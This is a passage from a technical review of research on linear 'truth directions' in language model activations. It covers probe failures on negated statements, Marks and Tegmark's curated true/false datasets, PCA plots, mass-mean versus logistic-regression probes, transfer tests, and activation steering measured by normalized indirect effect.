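| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, with other negations in training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

Without negations in training, the probes scored below 50% in five of the six cases. An accuracy of 37% still carries information, because reversing every classification would give 63%. A probe unaffected by "not" would get a negated sentence wrong whenever it got the original right, so its accuracy would fall from about 82% to about 18%. The five low scores fell between 18% and 50%, as if "not" had only part of its proper effect.

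Levinstein and Herrmann then made the task easier by training new probes on all seven topics, including the affirmative versions of the test sentences, and on the negated sentences from the other topic. For the test on negated facts, these were 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy still reached only 53 to 63%.

Contrast-consistent search should have coped better, since it relies on pairs of opposite statements. Levinstein and Herrmann gave it sentences paired with their negations, and its accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible result because one may choose which end of the direction means "true". The loss was nevertheless close to zero. At layer 56 the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it had simply learned to detect the "not". Burns and colleagues subtract the averages of the two groups to prevent this,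 but here the step didn't help. (These figures come from a probe with one hidden layer, though the other versions they tried had similar results.)

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some feature that accompanies truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. The experiment doesn't rule out a better signal in the model, because they looked only at the last nine layers and used flexible probes, which easily pick up incidental patterns. They also acknowledge that some of the sentences were doubtful, such as one labelled true that says humans have five senses. They expected more negated examples in training to produce better probes, but they also had conceptual objections to the whole approach.

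### Datasets that separate truth from its companions

Marks and Tegmark first presented their work at a workshop of the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, where they wrote that such failures had made the search for truth in activations controversial. In their October 2023 paper, they studied LLaMA-13B. In a 2024 revision, they switched to the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so results attributed to the same paper can come from different models.

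By truth they mean the truth or falsehood of a declarative factual statement, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." They exclude three things that other researchers have studied under the same name:

- Question answering. The text "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value in their sense, although "France" is the correct answer.
- Deception, such as an insincere "I like that plan".
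- Compliance. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model says that Paris is in Egypt, it has followed the instruction, though the sentence is false.

With the first exclusion they set aside the task on which the Harvard group had trained its probes.

Most of the datasets have a single template, and all the curated ones contain short statements about uncontroversial matters.

| Dataset | Typical statement |
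|---|---|
| cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. (true) |
| neg_cities | The city of Paris is not in France. (false) |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. (false) |
| neg_sp_en_trans | The same sentences with "does not mean" |
| larger_than, smaller_than | Fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one. (false) |
| cities_cities_conj | It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]. |
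| cities_cities_disj | It is the case either that [statement 1] or that [statement 2]. |
| companies_true_false | ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg. (true) |
| common_claim_true_false | Rabbits can partially digest memories. (false) |
| counterfact_true_false | Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish. (true) |
| likely | Text of any kind that ends in a likely or an unlikely token |

Marks and Tegmark put much of their work into removing shortcuts that a probe could learn instead of truth. If each city had one true sentence and one naming a country picked uniformly at random, most sentences ending in "China" would be true, because so many of the large cities are Chinese. A probe could then learn to label any sentence with "China" in it as true. They therefore chose the false countries in proportion to how often each appears in the true sentences. They left out cities with fewer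 than 500,000 inhabitants, city-states, and any city that shares its name with another on the list. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted the ambiguous ones.

To make half of the "and" sentences true, the researchers made each part true with probability 1/√2, about 71%, independently of the other. With a probability of 50%, only a quarter of the sentences would have been true. In the "either … or" sentences, each part was true with probability 1 − 1/√2, about 29%, so that both were false half the time.

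The number sets use the 45 numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten, which gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs. Marks and Tegmark chose this range because LLaMA-13B represents the sizes of numbers on an uneven scale, with one and ten much further apart than fifty and sixty. Over a wider range, differences in size would have hidden everything else in the plots.

Marks and Tegmark took the last three factual sets in the table from other sources and left the wording largely unchanged. The sentences about companies come from Azaria and Mitchell. GPT-3 wrote the common claims, and people labelled them. Marks and Tegmark kept only the claims on which the labellers agreed, but some are still ambiguous, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", which is labelled "true". These sets test whether patterns found in the tidy data also hold in messier data.

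#### Truth against probability

A model trained to predict text must represent which words are likely, and true sentences are often more likely than false ones. A direction that seems to track truth might therefore track probability instead. Marks and Tegmark guard against this in two ways.

The "likely" set contains text unrelated to truth. The researchers had LLaMA-13B generate up to 100 tokens of free text, then ended each piece with either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. A probe trained to tell the two endings apart learns only about probability, so it can be used to check how much of the apparent truth signal is due to probability.

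The negated sets are the stronger safeguard against confusing probability with truth. True statements are clearly more probable than false ones in the cities set, but they tend to be less probable in the negated sets. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of a negated statement has a correlation of −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the whole sentence. For example, "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false, but "China" is still a more likely word after "Beijing" than "Poland". Similarly, LLaMA-13B assigns the highest probability to "Asia" as the next word after "China is not a country in".

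A probe that detects probability, or one that detects whether a city and a country belong together, would therefore do well on the cities set and worse than chance on the negated sets. Levinstein and Herrmann's table shows this pattern, so association is a plausible explanation for their results. In the number sets, truth and probability are roughly uncorrelated. For example, LLaMA-13B assigns a higher probability to the false sentence "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

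None of the datasets separates truth from common belief, and Marks and Tegmark say they did not try to distinguish the two. Educated people accept every true statement in the curated sets.

### Where the model stores its verdict

The 2024 revision uses activation patching to decide which activations to examine for a truth direction. In this experiment, researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another and see what changes.

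The prompt contains a few statements, each followed by "This statement is:" and the verdict TRUE or FALSE. The last statement is "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", and here the verdict is missing. A second prompt is identical except that it has "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save the residual stream at every token and every layer.
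2. Run it on the Chicago prompt, but overwrite the vector at one token and one layer with the saved vector from the same place.
3. Let the model finish, and record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next token.
4. Repeat this for every combination of token and layer.

If swapping an activation moves the model from FALSE towards TRUE, that activation carries information that affects the model's answer. Most swaps have little effect, but in LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found three groups of activations that do affect the answer. The first is over the name of the city, where the two prompts differ, and presumably represents Chicago or Toronto. The second is at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The third is over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, in layers between those of the other two groups.

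Marks and Tegmark interpret this middle group as storing the statement's truth value. Its position is consistent with that, since activations at earlier tokens can't reflect the whole statement. The swap shows that the model's verdict depends on these activations, but it replaces the entire vector, including anything else that differs between the two prompts. For instance, the vector over the full stop may also record that the statement is about a Canadian city, and a later layer could work out the verdict from that. Patching narrows down which activations matter, but experiments that change only one direction are needed to establish what the model stores in them.

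Marks and Tegmark compare the full stop's role to a similar pattern in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), which tested how a model represents mood in short stories about several people. In that study, researchers swapped the content that attention heads pick up from earlier tokens. Swapping it for a whole phrase reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Swapping it for the comma alone reduced the preference by 37%, about as much as swapping it for the words before the comma (38%). The model seems to store a summary of a clause at the punctuation mark that ends it and use it later.

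The extent of this behaviour varies between models. Marks and Tegmark note that LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model they studied, shows it only in some contexts. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment on three smaller models. In GPT-2 and a DeepSeek model, information from the first sentence appeared to move to its full stop in the early layers, but swapping the full stop in Google's Gemma had a negligible effect. Activations read only at the full stop may therefore miss some of the information a model uses.

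### Pictures without labels

The residual stream of LLaMA-13B has 5,120 entries, so nobody can look at it directly. Marks and Tegmark reduced it to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. One subtracts the average activation x̄ from each activation xᵢ and then looks for the vector v of length 1 that maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ (v · (xᵢ − x̄))²

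This v is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The researchers plot each statement's position along the first two components, then colour the points according to whether the statement is true.

PCA does not use the true/false labels, so its plots are more persuasive than a probe's accuracy on its training data. A linear probe with 5,120 weights can separate 1,980 points under almost any labeling, because there are more dimensions than points. But with PCA, if true and false statements form separate clouds along the first two components, the difference between them must be among the largest sources of variation in the data.

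In the October 2023 version of their paper and its interactive data explorer, Marks and Tegmark find that true and false statements separate in most of the simple datasets. At layer 12 of LLaMA-13B, true and false statements form two clouds with little overlap in the datasets about cities and Spanish words and in larger_than. The smaller_than statements separate less cleanly in two dimensions. A third component improves the separation, though the researchers do not know why it is needed.

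Marks and Tegmark also removed the top few components from the activations and trained a linear probe on the rest, which held almost no information the probe could use to separate true statements from false ones. Li and colleagues had found that a second direction at right angles to the first still carried some information about the truth of answers. The two results are compatible because the top few components span more than one direction, but for Marks and Tegmark's simpler statements, the information about truth is confined to a small part of the space.

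#### What else the pictures contain

Principal components follow whatever varies most, which need not be truth. In the larger_than dataset, the true and false clouds also spread along a second axis, which Marks and Tegmark noticed tracks the absolute difference between the two numbers. They were surprised that the clouds are equally far apart whether that difference is small or large. The claim that fifty-one is larger than fifty-two, for example, lies as far from the true statements as a claim that is wrong by a much wider margin. A measure of plausibility would presumably separate the close cases less well.

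Some of the sentences that join two statements about cities form a small separate cluster for another reason, which is that both halves name the same country. China and India appear most often in this cluster because they have the most cities in the list.

In the uncurated datasets, such incidental features dominate. The company sentences form three clusters, one per template, and true and false statements hardly separate. The common claims have no template and still show some separation, which Marks and Tegmark call "quite shocking". When they plotted the uncurated statements along the principal components of the cities set, true and false statements separated. This is the first sign of something shared across subjects, because the components come from sentences about geography alone, while the plotted statements concern companies, animals and much else.

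Marks and Tegmark also projected the factual datasets onto the principal components of the "likely" set. True and false statements separate somewhat along those too, so probability explains only part of the structure.

### Axes that disagree

If a model had a single truth direction and nothing else interfered, the axis from false to true would point the same way in every dataset. It often does, but the exceptions are more informative, and the clearest ones involve statements that are opposites of each other.

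The 2024 revision plots the larger_than and smaller_than datasets together. In LLaMA-2-13B, each set separates into true and false, but the two axes point in opposite directions. A natural explanation is that the model represents whether the first number is larger. That feature matches truth in larger_than and falsehood in smaller_than, so it would look like a truth direction in either dataset alone. In LLaMA-2-70B the two axes line up, as they should if the model represents truth itself. In the 7-billion-parameter model, according to Marks, each set looks much as it does in the 13B model, but the combined plot is degenerate.

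Statements about cities and their negations show a similar change, but across the layers of a single model. In the 2023 version, the activations in layer 6 of LLaMA-13B carry no useful information about either set. In layer 8, the axes that separate true from false statements in the two sets point in opposite directions, and by layer 10 they are at right angles. The revision reports that in LLaMA-2 the axes go from opposed to right angles and then align in later layers.

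(These joint pictures hide one thing. The researchers subtract each dataset's own average before plotting, because the negated statements as a group otherwise sit apart from the affirmative ones. A probe with a fixed cut-off would have to cope with that gap.)

#### One hypothesis for the misalignment

Axes at right angles might mean that the model has no general truth feature and instead represents the truth of affirmative and negated statements with separate features. Marks and Tegmark favour a different explanation, which they call misalignment from correlational inconsistency. They suppose that the model has a general truth feature, but that a second feature correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. This second feature could represent, for example, whether the city is in the country named.

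A simplified version of the idea reproduces the sequence in the pictures. Suppose that, apart from unrelated variation, the activation for a statement is

x = tT + aA

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and a is +1 if the city belongs to the country and −1 if it doesn't. T and A are two vectors at right angles, one for truth and one for association. In the cities set, t and a are always equal, so the vector from the average false statement to the average true one is 2(T + A). In neg_cities they are always opposite, and the vector is 2(T − A). The cosine of the angle between these two axes is

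(|T|² − |A|²) / (|T|² + |A|²)

A cosine of −1 means opposite directions, 0 a right angle and +1 the same direction. If A is three times as long as T, the cosine is −0.8, so the axes are nearly opposed. It is 0 when A and T are equally long and +0.8 when T is three times as long as A. The axes would turn as Marks and Tegmark observed if association appears first and truth gradually becomes larger than it.

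The same model explains why probes can score below chance. A probe that has learned T + A from affirmative sentences will tend to label negated ones backwards whenever A is longer than T. Training on statements together with their negations should help, because adding the two axes, T + A and T − A, cancels A and leaves only T. Levinstein and Herrmann included some negations in training and gained only a little, but their negated sentences were few and came from a different topic than the test.

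Later measurements support the idea that association, or something like it, comes first. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares two directions from a 2024 account of negation. One is a general truth direction, and the other separates true from false affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction explains about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%, but by the middle layers the general direction explains more. The paper treats the reversing direction as a temporary stage in the model's processing.

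### Depth and size

In LLaMA-13B, true and false simple statements begin to separate in the early middle layers, and the change is rapid. True and false sentences that join two statements with "and" separate about four layers later. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model builds up concepts in stages, and it plausibly has to evaluate the two halves before it can evaluate the whole.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found a smaller delay in a newer model. Its probes, trained on simple affirmative and negated statements, did best on compound sentences and open-domain facts at layer 16 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, two layers deeper than on the simple templates. This delay isn't strictly comparable to the earlier one, because it is based on where a probe's accuracy peaks rather than where clusters become visible. In Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary linear probe's accuracy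 fluctuated from layer to layer and showed no such clear pattern.

True and false statements remain separable in the late layers of LLaMA-13B, but the difference no longer appears in the top few components. Marks and Tegmark guess that the model by then mainly represents features it needs to predict the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers in their experiment with negated sentences because they assumed that a model evaluates truth only after processing grammar and word meaning, but that evaluation may have been easier to find in much earlier layers. The Harvard group's most accurate attention heads were also in the early and middle layers.

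After comparing model sizes in the 2024 revision, Marks and Tegmark proposed that models represent increasingly abstract features as they grow. Small models represent surface characteristics of their input. Medium-sized models may represent concepts such as "closely associated" or "correctly recalled fact", which separate true from false statements in a particular dataset but fail where the concept doesn't match truth. Only the large models seem to have a feature that separates true from false across subjects as different as geography and arithmetic. They think the same progression may occur within a single model, from its early layers to its later ones, and the rotation of the city axes is the best evidence for this.

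In their abstract for the 2023 workshop, Marks and Tegmark claimed evidence that language models represent the truth of factual statements linearly. In the revised abstract, they accordingly restricted the claim to models "at sufficient scale". That restriction rests on three sizes from one family of models, which is too few to show where the threshold lies or whether size matters rather than capability. The result for the middle size, LLaMA-2-13B, is still a practical warning for anyone who wants to use a truth direction, because the direction from larger_than would rank the false statements in smaller_than above the true ones.

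## The mass-mean probe and the tests of transfer and cause

Many directions can separate the clusters that true and false statements form in a plot of the model's activations, so Marks and Tegmark compared several ways of choosing one. They tested whether each direction classifies statements from other datasets, and whether pushing activations along it changes whether the model labels a statement true or false. The simplest choice, the mass-mean direction, did best overall.

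### The difference of the means, with and without a correction

If μ⁺ is the average of the true activations and μ⁻ the average of the false ones, the mass-mean direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The Harvard group had already shifted attention heads along this vector, and Marks and Tegmark took the name from there. They also turned it into a probe:

p(x) = sigmoid(θ·x)

Before using it they subtract the dataset's overall average from every activation, so a point halfway between the two groups scores 0.5. A second version includes a correction for the way the activations vary:

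p(x) = sigmoid(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much each entry of the activation vector varies, and how strongly each pair of entries varies together, among statements with the same label. It is computed after subtracting μ⁺ from the activations for true statements and μ⁻ from those for false ones, so that the difference between the groups doesn't count as variation.

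An example with two-entry activations can show what the correction does. Suppose there are equally many true and false statements, with the true ones centred on (1, 0) and the false ones on (−1, 0). Both groups are normally distributed with covariance matrix [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], so within each group the two entries each have a standard deviation of 1 and are strongly correlated. The mean difference is (2, 0), so a probe along it uses only the first entry and classifies 84% of the statements correctly.

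The second entry has the same average in both groups, so it can't be used by itself to tell true statements from false ones, but it can be used to remove noise from the first. When the second entry is high, the first is probably high too, for reasons unrelated to truth. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the group averages at 1 and −1, which raises accuracy to 95%. The corrected probe makes this subtraction, since Σ⁻¹θ is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from the mean difference.

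Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction for the same reason. Suppose a model represents truth and some unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles. A statement's position along the truth direction then depends partly on the unrelated feature. A method that optimizes only for correct labels will tilt the probe away from that feature to cancel its influence. Such overlaps may be common, because models may represent more features than they have dimensions.

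The tilt helps with classification but makes the direction less suitable for changing an activation. Adding (2, 0) to the average false point, (−1, 0), gives exactly the true average. Moving the false point along the corrected direction until the corrected probe gives it the same score as the true average takes it to about (0.22, −0.98). This covers only 61% of the distance along the truth axis and changes the second entry, which is unrelated to truth, by almost a full standard deviation.

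Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings know this problem. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder can put weight on a source with no relevant signal to cancel correlated noise. The remedy there is to multiply the decoder's weights by the covariance of the data, which recovers the pattern the signal produces. In the example, multiplying (1, −0.8) by Σ gives (0.36, 0), which again points along the mean difference.

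### When the correction equals logistic regression

Marks and Tegmark link the corrected probe to logistic regression with a theorem. Suppose that the true activations follow a multivariate bell curve centred on m, and the false ones a bell curve centred on −m with the same covariance matrix Σ. Then logistic regression finds a direction proportional to Σ⁻¹m. One can see why from the log odds that a statement is true, assuming equal numbers of both kinds:

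log [P(true | x) / P(false | x)] = 2mᵀ Σ⁻¹ x

The squared terms of the two bell curves cancel because both have the same Σ. The mean difference is θ = 2m, so the right-hand side is the input to the corrected probe's sigmoid. Logistic regression fits a formula of this form, and with enough data it finds the same direction.

The theorem explains why the corrected probe is about as accurate as logistic regression on statements like those it was trained on. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only to such statements and use the plain mean difference on every other dataset, because Σ describes how the training statements vary and other statements may vary differently. If the two entries in the example were uncorrelated in a new dataset, the corrected direction's accuracy would fall from 95% to 78%, and with a correlation of −0.8 it would fall to 72%. The plain mean difference would stay at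 84% in both cases.

Real activations also have more entries than most of the datasets have statements, so the estimated Σ has no ordinary inverse, and countless different trained probes can fit the same labels. The data determine the difference between the two averages uniquely.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied what goes wrong when a linear probe is free to choose. They trained regression probes, which predict a number and not a yes-or-no label. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

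w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activation and the target along that direction, σ² is the activation's variance there, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can receive an enormous weight, because the probe divides an accidental covariance by a tiny variance.

One test measured whether editing activations could change the decade in which Llama-2-7B placed a person's birth. The probe fitted without a penalty had the lowest error on the birth years it was fitted to, but editing along its direction left the model's squared error at 13.7, the same as with no edit. Editing along the direction of a probe with a well-chosen penalty reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained on the outcome of edits reduced it to 6.4.

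As λ grows, the probe's direction approaches the direction of covariance with the target. For a true/false label, this is the direction of the difference between the class means, so one can regard the mass-mean probe as a regression probe with an extremely strong penalty. This would protect it from the failure that Emneby and colleagues describe. It wouldn't necessarily make it the best choice, since too strong a penalty made the edits on the birth years less effective again. Their theory doesn't cover logistic regression, so it supports the argument about tilting only by analogy.

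### Why erasing or pushing favours the mean difference

The mean difference also matters in concept erasure, which means changing activations so that a classifier can no longer recover a concept from them. *LEACE* (2023), from the research group EleutherAI and three other institutions, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because, for the usual convex loss functions, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. If the averages coincide, the classifier therefore can't do better than by giving every statement the same score.

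If projecting out a single direction removes all linearly recoverable information about whether statements are true or false, that direction must therefore be the mean difference. In the two-entry example, deleting the first entry leaves only the second, which averages 0 in both groups, so no linear probe can use it. Deleting the corrected direction instead leaves enough information for 68% accuracy, even though probing along that direction gave 95%.

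This weakens the conclusion of Li and colleagues that truth occupies several dimensions. They based it on the success of a second probe at right angles to the first, but in the example, which has only one truth direction, such a probe also reaches 68% accuracy because the first probe is tilted. Truth may still have several dimensions in LLaMA, but their experiment can't establish that.

EleutherAI's *diff in means*, a post written in response to Marks and Tegmark's result, gives a reason to prefer the mean difference, θ, for pushing activations as well. Nobody knows which concept a model uses. It might be "commonly believed", which only partly overlaps with truth. Suppose the model computes its concept from an activation x with some linear formula β·x + α, and that this formula predicts the researchers' labels at least slightly better than a constant would. Then β·θ must be positive, because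 otherwise the formula would score true statements no higher on average than false ones and would predict the labels no better than a constant. Adding θ to an activation therefore moves the formula's output towards "true" for any such β, and no other direction has this guarantee.

Suppose the model in the example classifies statements by the sum of the first entry and twice the second, so β = (1, 2). This sum classifies about 64% of the statements correctly. Pushing by (2, 0) raises the sum by 2. The equivalent push along the corrected direction, (1.22, −0.98), lowers it by 0.73, so the model treats the statement as less true even though the corrected probe's truth score rises.

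The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, so the effect could be very small. It also assumes a linear reading, but the layers after an edit are not linear. It doesn't explain why mean differences classify new kinds of statement so well, which EleutherAI leaves as an open problem.

### Transfer to other datasets

In the October 2023 version, Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on layer 12 of LLaMA-13B using 80% of one dataset, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on every other dataset in full. They used logistic regression, the mass-mean probe and contrast-consistent search, which was trained on pairs of opposite statements. For comparison, they also prompted the model directly with five labelled examples from the dataset, and kept the best of five such prompts.

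Probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one", correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish translations with every method. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so the probes are very unlikely to have done this by recognising a subject. They may still have relied on something other than truth that both kinds of statement share, such as how surprising the last word is.

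Probes trained on text with likely and unlikely endings test whether the probes trained on truth had learned only probability. They did clearly better than chance on cities but poorly on the number comparisons, and fell below chance on negated statements, where truth and probability are opposed. A probe that had learned only probability therefore could not have matched the probes trained on truth.

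Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as Marks and Tegmark's hypothesis of inconsistent correlations predicts, because features such as association then cancel out. After training on cities and neg_cities, the mass-mean probe averaged 86% accuracy, contrast-consistent search 84% and logistic regression 73%. Levinstein and Herrmann had found contrast-consistent search barely better than chance on pairs of the same kind, but they had used a different model, later layers and less tidy sentences, and it's unclear which difference mattered most.

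The 2024 revision tested the three sizes of LLaMA-2, and the larger models' probes transferred better. This matches the pictures, in which the axes for larger_than and smaller_than lined up only in the largest model. The choice of training data should matter less in that model, because the opposite statements have less to cancel.

Marks and Tegmark subtract each test dataset's own average before applying a probe, and all these accuracies depend on that step. Because the datasets are about half true and half false, it puts the cut-off roughly in the right place. Someone with a single statement has no such average to subtract. Marks and Tegmark found that many of their training sets did not determine a good cut-off, and they left the problem to others. The transfer results are evidence of a shared direction, but they do not show that the probes are ready to use as lie detectors.

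### Pushing a statement from false to true

A probe that transfers well might still be detecting something the model never uses. The patching experiment replaced whole activation vectors, while the next experiment changes them along only one direction.

The prompt has the same format as in the patching experiment, with statements about Spanish words. The last statement, for example that "uno" means "floor", has no label. If this statement is false, the researchers add a truth direction to the residual stream at its last word and the punctuation that follows, and if it is true, they subtract the direction. The model then finishes as usual, and they record the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE.

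To compare directions fairly, "The Geometry of Truth" scales each one so that adding it once to the average activation for false statements makes its own probe give the same output as it does for the average activation for true statements. The mass-mean direction, θ, needs no scaling.

#### The normalized indirect effect

Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a set of statements. The normalized indirect effect, or NIE, of pushing false statements towards true is

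NIE = (D after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

When true statements are pushed towards false, the true and false statements swap places in the formula. An NIE of 0 means the push had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model responds to the altered statements, on average, as it does to unaltered statements of the other kind.

In the October 2023 experiment, D was −0.45 for false statements and 0.55 for true ones, a gap of 1.00. Adding a multiple of the mass-mean direction from cities and neg_cities raised D for the false statements to 0.43, an NIE of 0.88. Subtracting it lowered D for the true statements to −0.79, an NIE of 1.34. This NIE exceeds 1 because D fell below its normal value for false statements. The model's average probability for TRUE on the true statements was 77% before the subtraction, and its average probability for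 FALSE was 89% afterward.

The table gives the NIE for the most informative directions. The 2023 paper reports only differences in probability, so the NIEs in its rows are calculated from those differences, as shown above.

| Model | Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (2023) | cities | mass-mean | 0.70 | 1.32 |
| | cities | logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.56 |
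| | cities and neg_cities | mass-mean | 0.88 | 1.34 |
| | cities and neg_cities | contrast-consistent search | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| | cities and neg_cities | logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| | likely | mass-mean | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-2-13B (2024) | cities and neg_cities | mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| | cities and neg_cities | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |

In the revision, mass-mean directions had a larger effect than logistic regression directions in 14 of 16 comparisons across the 13B and 70B models, though their lead was much smaller in the 70B model. The example with two entries suggests why they should have a larger effect. If the model uses one axis to represent truth, part of any shift along a tilted direction changes something else.

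The two halves of the table are not directly comparable because the push strengths differ. In 2023 the researchers changed a single layer, tried many multiples of each direction, and reported the best. Logistic regression then nearly matched the mass-mean direction on false statements, 0.84 against 0.88, but it needed 47 times its unit push, compared with 15 times for the mass-mean direction. So part of logistic regression's weakness in 2024 may be due to pushes that were too short rather than to its direction. Strength doesn't explain the whole difference, because the tuned mass-mean push remained far ahead on true statements.

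Marks and Tegmark also expected that a direction close to the model's own would need a multiple near 1, but none of the directions they tested did. Even the mass-mean direction from cities alone needed multiples of 4 and 6, and adding the negated statements raised these to 15 and 9. This increase does not necessarily mean that the combined data gave a worse direction. Adding the negated statements cancels the association between city and country, which leaves a shorter vector that needs a larger multiple for the same effect.

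Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) independently repeated the main 2024 test in *MURANO*, a software framework for such experiments from the Technical University of Darmstadt. They obtained 0.88 and 0.98, compared with the original 0.85 and 0.97. Their probes' accuracies differed from the published ones by up to 10.5 percentage points, so the causal result reproduced more closely than some of the transfer results. They computed θ at layer 14 and added it, unscaled, at the two tokens in every layer from 8 to 14. The residual stream keeps what each layer adds, so the seven additions total roughly seven times θ. Like the Harvard intervention, this moves an activation well beyond the average for true statements.

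#### What an NIE of one half can mean

NIE scores near the middle of the scale are hard to interpret. If a push disrupted the model's answer so that it no longer favoured either label, D would be 0 for both true and false statements. With the 2023 baselines, that push would still score 0.45 on false statements and 0.55 on true ones.

Some of the weaker results are about this size. The logistic-regression direction from cities scored 0.56 on true statements because it left the two labels almost equally probable, with FALSE ahead by one percentage point. The 2024 value of 0.52 for logistic regression could have a similar explanation, whereas values near 1 require the model to clearly favor the opposite label.

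*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a test that guards against some of these side effects. It measures how much the probability of the correct answer changes between pushes in opposite directions, then subtracts the same quantity for a randomly chosen token. If the push shifts all tokens alike, the result is zero. The NIE includes no such comparison because it is calculated from the two labels alone.

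Marks and Tegmark ran one other control, in which they applied the push at the ends of earlier statements in the prompt, whose labels were already given. This had no effect. If the direction made the model more likely to output TRUE wherever it was added, it should have worked there too. So the push appears to change something about the particular statement where it is applied.

### Two results that do not fit

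Marks and Tegmark found one direction that classified statements well but steered the model badly, and another that classified badly but steered well, although one would expect the two abilities to go together.

Although directions from the "likely" set classify badly, the mass-mean direction steers the model well. In 2023 the researchers called its effect small and inconsistent, but on the NIE scale it closes 68% and 74% of the gap, about as much as the logistic-regression direction from cities did on false statements. In the revised paper, they acknowledge that the mismatch between classification and steering is puzzling.

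The choice of test statements may explain this result. The experiment uses affirmative sentences about Spanish words, in which the true translation is presumably also the more expected one. If the "likely" direction encodes how expected the last word was, adding it could lead the model to accept a wrong translation. A test on negated translations, where truth and probability are strongly opposed, would distinguish the two. If the direction carried only probability, adding it there should push verdicts the wrong way.

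Simple geometry could also produce the mismatch. Suppose the model uses only the first entry in the two-entry example, and consider the direction (1, 3). It classifies only 60% of the statements correctly because the second entry adds noise, but pushing by (2, 6) still changes the first entry by the full 2. A push can therefore work even when noise from other features makes its direction a poor classifier, as long as the push has some component along the axis the model uses.

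A direction from the number comparisons shows the opposite pattern. It transfers well to other datasets but steers LLaMA-2-13B only weakly. The corrected direction in the example shows that this is possible, since it classified 95% of the statements but moved some readings the wrong way. However, the mass-mean direction was supposed to avoid that problem. If the direction comes from larger_than and smaller_than together, there is another possible explanation. The axes of these two sets point in opposite directions in this model, so they mostly cancel when combined. The remaining vector may point the right way but be too short to have much effect at a fixed strength. Trying several multiples of it, as in 2023, would test this.

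Later researchers found the same mismatch with other methods. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) extracted 14 directions, each specific to one domain, and one general direction from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering along most of the specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the general one slightly reduced it. The effects were larger where the model was already confident, so steering mostly strengthened answers that were already correct rather than turning wrong ones into right ones.

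*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) analyses mathematically why a probe can mispredict the effect of an edit. The edit may differ from the pattern in which the feature naturally appears, as with the tilted direction. The model's response may also be curved, so that the effect of a small push is a poor guide to the effect of a large one. This curvature matters for pushes many times the length of θ.

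### How far the causal evidence reaches

The experiment is considerably stronger evidence than a test of accuracy. The researchers took a direction from bare statements about cities, which the model had not been asked to judge, and used it to reverse the model's labels for statements about Spanish vocabulary. If the model had no representation of truth, some other feature would have to accompany truth across both subjects, continue to do so when negated statements were added to the training data, and influence the model's labels. Whether a statement is commonly believed could be such a feature, but the link between a city and its country is too specific.

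However, the push changes only one label, in a prompt that has just shown the model how to label statements. The main results all come from one set of 354 short translations. They don't show that the same direction affects what a model writes when it isn't asked to judge a statement, or that it would stop the model from repeating a misconception. The Harvard experiment tested answers of that kind, but it intervened on attention heads and used data from TruthfulQA, so neither experiment provides the evidence the other lacks.

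In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the causal test to Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using the same TRUE/FALSE format. They computed mean differences from some datasets and used them to steer the models' verdicts on others, for six test sets in all. Directions from a base model also worked in its fine-tuned versions. The effect is therefore not limited to LLaMA-2 or to statements about Spanish words, though the measured outcome is still a TRUE or FALSE label.

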